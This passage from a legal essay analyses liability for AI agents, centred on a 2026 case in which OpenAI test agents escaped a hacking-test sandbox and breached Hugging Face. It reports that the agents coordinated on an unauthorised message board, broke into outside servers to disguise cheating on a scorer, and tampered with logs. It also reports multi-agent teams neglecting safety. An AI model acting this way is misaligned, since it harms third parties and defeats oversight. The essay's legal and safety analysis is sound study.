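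Both schemes are harder to apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a small firm downloads one and builds an agent around it without a permission check, and the agent destroys a stranger's records. The model's developer can't see the agent's logs, update the firm's copy or switch it off.

*Acting with AI* places the duty to keep logs on whoever controls the logging. Here that is the small firm, which also wrote the software where a confirmation step would go. That seems right, but *Acting with AI* concedes that it has no remedy when the liable party can't pay, and a small firm may well not have $1 million. Interface groups the model's developer with the builders of the surrounding software and suggests holding them jointly responsible. The victim can then sue the richer developer, but the developer may have to pay because of a missing check it had no way to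 install. If it gave the model away, it also can't cover the cost of accidents by charging more per task.

The developer did control the decision to release the model in a form it could never recall. A court can ask whether that decision was reasonable given what tests showed at the time, including how easily others could remove the model's safeguards. The developer should share the fault if the tests revealed a serious tendency to break into other systems, but not if the harm came only from the firm's missing check.

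### Teams of agents

Deployers can change the risk without changing an agent's permissions. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that groups of agents could behave less safely than the same model working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used five of Anthropic's Claude models to investigate why.

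In one task, agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

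Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Team members kept to their own part of the job, so they were less likely to test the whole system or to fix a danger they noticed. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only about 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for whether agents tested, noticed harm and attempted a fix. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

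The tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. That inconsistency is a reason for deployers to be cautious, because they can't predict how a team will behave from a developer's tests of a single agent. If the customer in the example replaced its one agent with nine, the estimate of one accident in 500,000 tasks would no longer apply. A careful customer would appoint a safety lead and test the team before giving it access to real servers. A developer that sells tools for building teams should test teams too, and Anthropic could not credibly claim it was unaware of the risk, since two of the study's four authors work there.

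Dividing fault is even harder when the agents come from different companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, describes a coordinating agent that picks specialist agents from other developers during a task, so no human chose the combination. Without a record of each hand-off, a court can't tell whose agent went wrong. She wants regulators to require these records and a verifiable identity for every agent, and suggests that legislators choose between joint liability, proportional shares and a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible.

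Proportional shares would serve victims worst, because without records there is no basis for the proportions. The presumption would work better. The victim would know whom to sue. The coordinating agent's developer is well placed to record each hand-off, and it would have a strong reason to do so because those records would be its best way to show that another company's agent caused the harm.

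## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and that nobody there knew about it for several days. OpenAI had built the agents, run them and set their task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once, with Hugging Face as the third party.

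The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs such tests in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide how well a model can hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began escaping the sandbox on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

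Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents and begin stopping the tests. On July 20 they connected the alert to the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on July 21.

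According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

### OpenAI's account of its own conduct

OpenAI's report describes several warnings before the intrusion.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the board |
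| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew about |
| July 7 | | The tests resumed |

The agents then escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. Monitoring gives some protection against unknown flaws, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already using automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work. It wasn't running them on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it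 used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

OpenAI also found problems in the training and the test. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating in similar ways. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked.

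In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". A lawyer would notice the difference, because "should have" is much closer to admitting carelessness.

### What outsiders were able to check

OpenAI invited the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of those took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

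They also corrected the common account that the agents were looking for the test's answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI found that the scorer didn't check for what the agents were trying to hide. The break-in therefore didn't improve their scores.

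However, OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only July 7 to 13. Their findings show what the agents did that week, but a negligence claim would depend largely on what staff did in the six weeks before it. The public has mostly OpenAI's own account of that earlier period. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the company's findings, but OpenAI's lawyers had hired it to assist them. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complained that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. So outsiders can't tell why the on-call staff thought on June 27 that the run could safely continue, though a court could order OpenAI to hand over the messages they exchanged.

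### LASST v. OpenAI

On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

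LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-access statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue for damages under that statute. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice. It also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by making outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST doesn't seek damages, and the Unfair Competition Law wouldn't allow them.

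LASST can sue under that law only if it lost money or property itself. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that diverted staff time counts as a loss if the organisation spent it countering a threat to its existing mission rather than on the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that briefing people on AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work.

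Knowledge is probably the hardest thing for LASST to prove. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". According to OpenAI's timeline, nobody there knew until July 20 that its own agents were involved in the Hugging Face breach. LASST could argue that staff knew enough because they restarted the tests knowing that agents kept breaking out. But someone can know that an agent might reach the internet without knowing that it is inside another company's servers. The public record doesn't suggest willful blindness either, because it shows that staff investigated alerts and underestimated what they found.

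LASST also alleges that the agents acted knowingly. Some had written that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. Courts routinely attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but doing the same with a model's written reasoning would be legally new. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but the plaintiff must still prove knowledge.

LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes this would change how the industry develops AI. The wording may be too narrow for that. If staff again failed to notice a break-in, OpenAI could say it hadn't knowingly caused it. An order requiring OpenAI to monitor every test and give a named person the power to stop a test would be more useful, though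 a judge might hesitate to supervise a laboratory so closely.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit". No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

Hugging Face has the more obvious claim. Under the computer-access statute, it could seek compensation that includes the reasonable cost of checking whether the agents had altered its systems. Ordinary negligence law might reject that cost as purely financial loss. Hugging Face would still have to prove knowledge. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called a lawsuit unlikely because the two companies had spent the previous fortnight praising each other. Whitmer cited unspecified "structural reasons". OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, and after the incident it gave the company access to its models with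 fewer restrictions on security work, so Hugging Face may have more to gain from cooperating than from suing. Cooperating would be a sensible business decision, but it also means the threat of damages does little to discipline OpenAI in this case.

### Official responses

California's law on advanced AI didn't require OpenAI to report the intrusion. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

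State attorneys general have relied on their existing powers. Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence (Park, 2026, *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August, and in September Florida's asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a lawsuit the state had filed in June, before the intrusion.

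A Senate subcommittee examined liability for rogue agents at a hearing in September, shortly before Senators Hawley and Murphy announced their bill on hacking by agents. Stanciuc reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies in October that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, so its delay was in noticing the break-in.

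On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026) noted that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the EU's AI Act. The Commission can fine companies under the Act, but a fine would not compensate Hugging Face.

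### Did OpenAI take reasonable care?

OpenAI had much of what a documented safety process should contain. It isolated the agents, tested the sandbox, monitored the network and had people on call. It also had a good reason to run the tests, since it uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

That reason justifies switching off the filters that stop a model from hacking, but not leaving the reasoning monitors off, because someone can watch an agent without making it worse at the test. OpenAI had already built the monitors, so extending them to these evaluations would mainly have taken computing power and staff time.

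Invented figures can illustrate how the Hand formula applies here. Suppose a break-in would cost outsiders $4 million, and after the events of May and June there was a one-in-four chance that another escape would lead to one. The expected harm would be $1 million. If monitoring would have prevented half of that, OpenAI should have been willing to spend up to $500,000 on it before restarting the tests. The true figures are unknown, but OpenAI's agents had already escaped, so it had much better evidence about the risk than the developer in the server example, which had to estimate the chance of a failure it had never seen.

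Staff followed some kind of process. On June 27 they investigated the alert and made a decision, and in July they repaired what they had found and reported a flaw to the software's maker. The process failed when information had to pass between groups. The June responders knew that agents were communicating through the software service, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't appreciate this. A company usually can't escape a negligence claim by showing that the employee who knew of a danger didn't make the decision.

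OpenAI's best argument is that it closed the routes it knew about and the agents then found new ones. This is less persuasive because monitoring, a complete block on internet access or a longer pause could have worked even against flaws that nobody had identified. On the public record, a jury could reasonably find that OpenAI was careless to restart the tests on July 7 without any of these precautions.

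OpenAI now requires monitoring on tests like these and expects staff to pause a test in the most serious cases if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A plaintiff generally couldn't use these later changes to prove negligence. But many American courts admit a company's investigation of what went wrong, so OpenAI's published findings may hurt its defense more than the changes do.

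The on-call staff may not deserve much of the blame. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. If so, the people who designed the process bear more responsibility than the staff on duty.

### Was the break-in foreseeable?

Nobody could have predicted the harm in full detail. Hundreds of agents working on separate tasks organised themselves and attacked another company to cheat a scorer's checks, but they were wrong about what it checked. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

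Courts don't require that much foresight. A suitable description would be that agents in a hacking test left the sandbox and entered someone else's computers. OpenAI had built the sandbox partly to prevent uncontrolled access to outside networks, so it had recognised this danger before the tests began. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that models cheating their way through infrastructure had been a focus of the job. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had escaped an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, and had then gone further than the researcher asked.

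A blogger claimed in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting exactly this behaviour. Such a paper's value to a plaintiff would depend on what it predicted. A general warning that models cheat on tests would add little to what staff saw for themselves in May.

The harm was therefore foreseeable by late May at the latest, and arguably before the tests started. Over the summer, the main change was in how likely and how serious it appeared. A careful company might have thought in April that a good sandbox was enough, but OpenAI had much less reason to think so by July 7. Developers have known since the reports of August 26 that agents may cooperate across separate tests and attack outsiders, so a company that ran the same test in the same way today would have almost no answer to a claim that it should have known.

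Proximate cause would be fairly easy to prove. The main danger of letting a hacking test escape is that it will hack someone, so Hugging Face's loss came directly from the risk that made the conduct careless.

### Does product liability apply to an unsold model?

The research model that led the attack probably falls outside product liability. American product liability law covers companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and OpenAI had done neither, since only a small number of its own staff used the model. The European directive excuses a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and Hugging Face couldn't claim under it anyway because it is a company.

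GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer case because OpenAI sells it, but the agents in the test ran without the safeguards that customers get. In a later OpenAI test, agents given ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A defect in the test version therefore wouldn't show that the commercial version was defective.

This is the gap for internal use that Ramakrishnan identified. It is a problem because a company's newest and least understood models are usually the ones it hasn't released yet. Hugging Face faced the same danger whether or not anyone could buy the model. Legislators could close the gap by applying the same rules to internal use, but negligence law already covers such use.

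### What strict liability would change

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its loss, which OpenAI has admitted. Nobody would need to examine what the on-call staff knew on June 27.

A court could consider treating hacking tests on the most capable models as abnormally dangerous. Few companies run them, and OpenAI still controlled the agents, so two of the usual objections to strict liability for AI are weaker here. But Judge Posner refused to apply strict liability to the chemical leak near Chicago because ordinary care would have prevented it. OpenAI's statement that monitoring would have given a day's warning supports the same conclusion, because a court has less need for strict liability when the evidence of carelessness is stronger. The lack of physical injury would be another obstacle.

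The bills in Rhode Island and New York fit the facts better, because a person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a crime. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make reasonable care irrelevant.

Strict liability might have added little to OpenAI's incentives here. The company paused some training and delayed its next model, Astra, which probably cost it far more than Hugging Face lost. Strict liability would matter more for incidents that attract no publicity, where the victim's claim may be the developer's only cost.

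It could also affect what companies disclose. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's technical report and from the METR and Redwood investigation, which OpenAI had invited. Other developers may decide to publish less. Under strict liability, a company would lose less by admitting that its staff had missed a warning, because it would have to pay for the damage anyway. But it would have a stronger reason to hide that its agents were responsible at all. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch.

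### When the failure would have been excusable

OpenAI didn't know about the flaws the agents used in July, but that alone doesn't excuse it, because a company testing how well a model finds unknown flaws should expect the model to find some in the sandbox.

If there had instead been no warnings in May, June or early July, OpenAI would have a much better case, because it could say that a tested sandbox had always held. A jury might still fault it for leaving the monitors off, but reasonable people could disagree about that.

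Suppose the warnings had come and OpenAI had responded by stopping the run on June 27, telling everyone responsible about the message board, and restarting only with monitors on and a named person ready to halt the test. Suppose the agents had then escaped through a new flaw and written nothing in their reasoning that would have alarmed a monitor. This isn't far-fetched, since METR and Redwood found that agents in the real incident tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. If staff had noticed the escape within hours, stopped everything and called Hugging Face, it would be hard to say what more anyone should have expected of them.

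In that version the failure would be excusable, and a negligence claim would probably not succeed. Hugging Face would still have had to investigate the breach and replace its credentials at its own expense.
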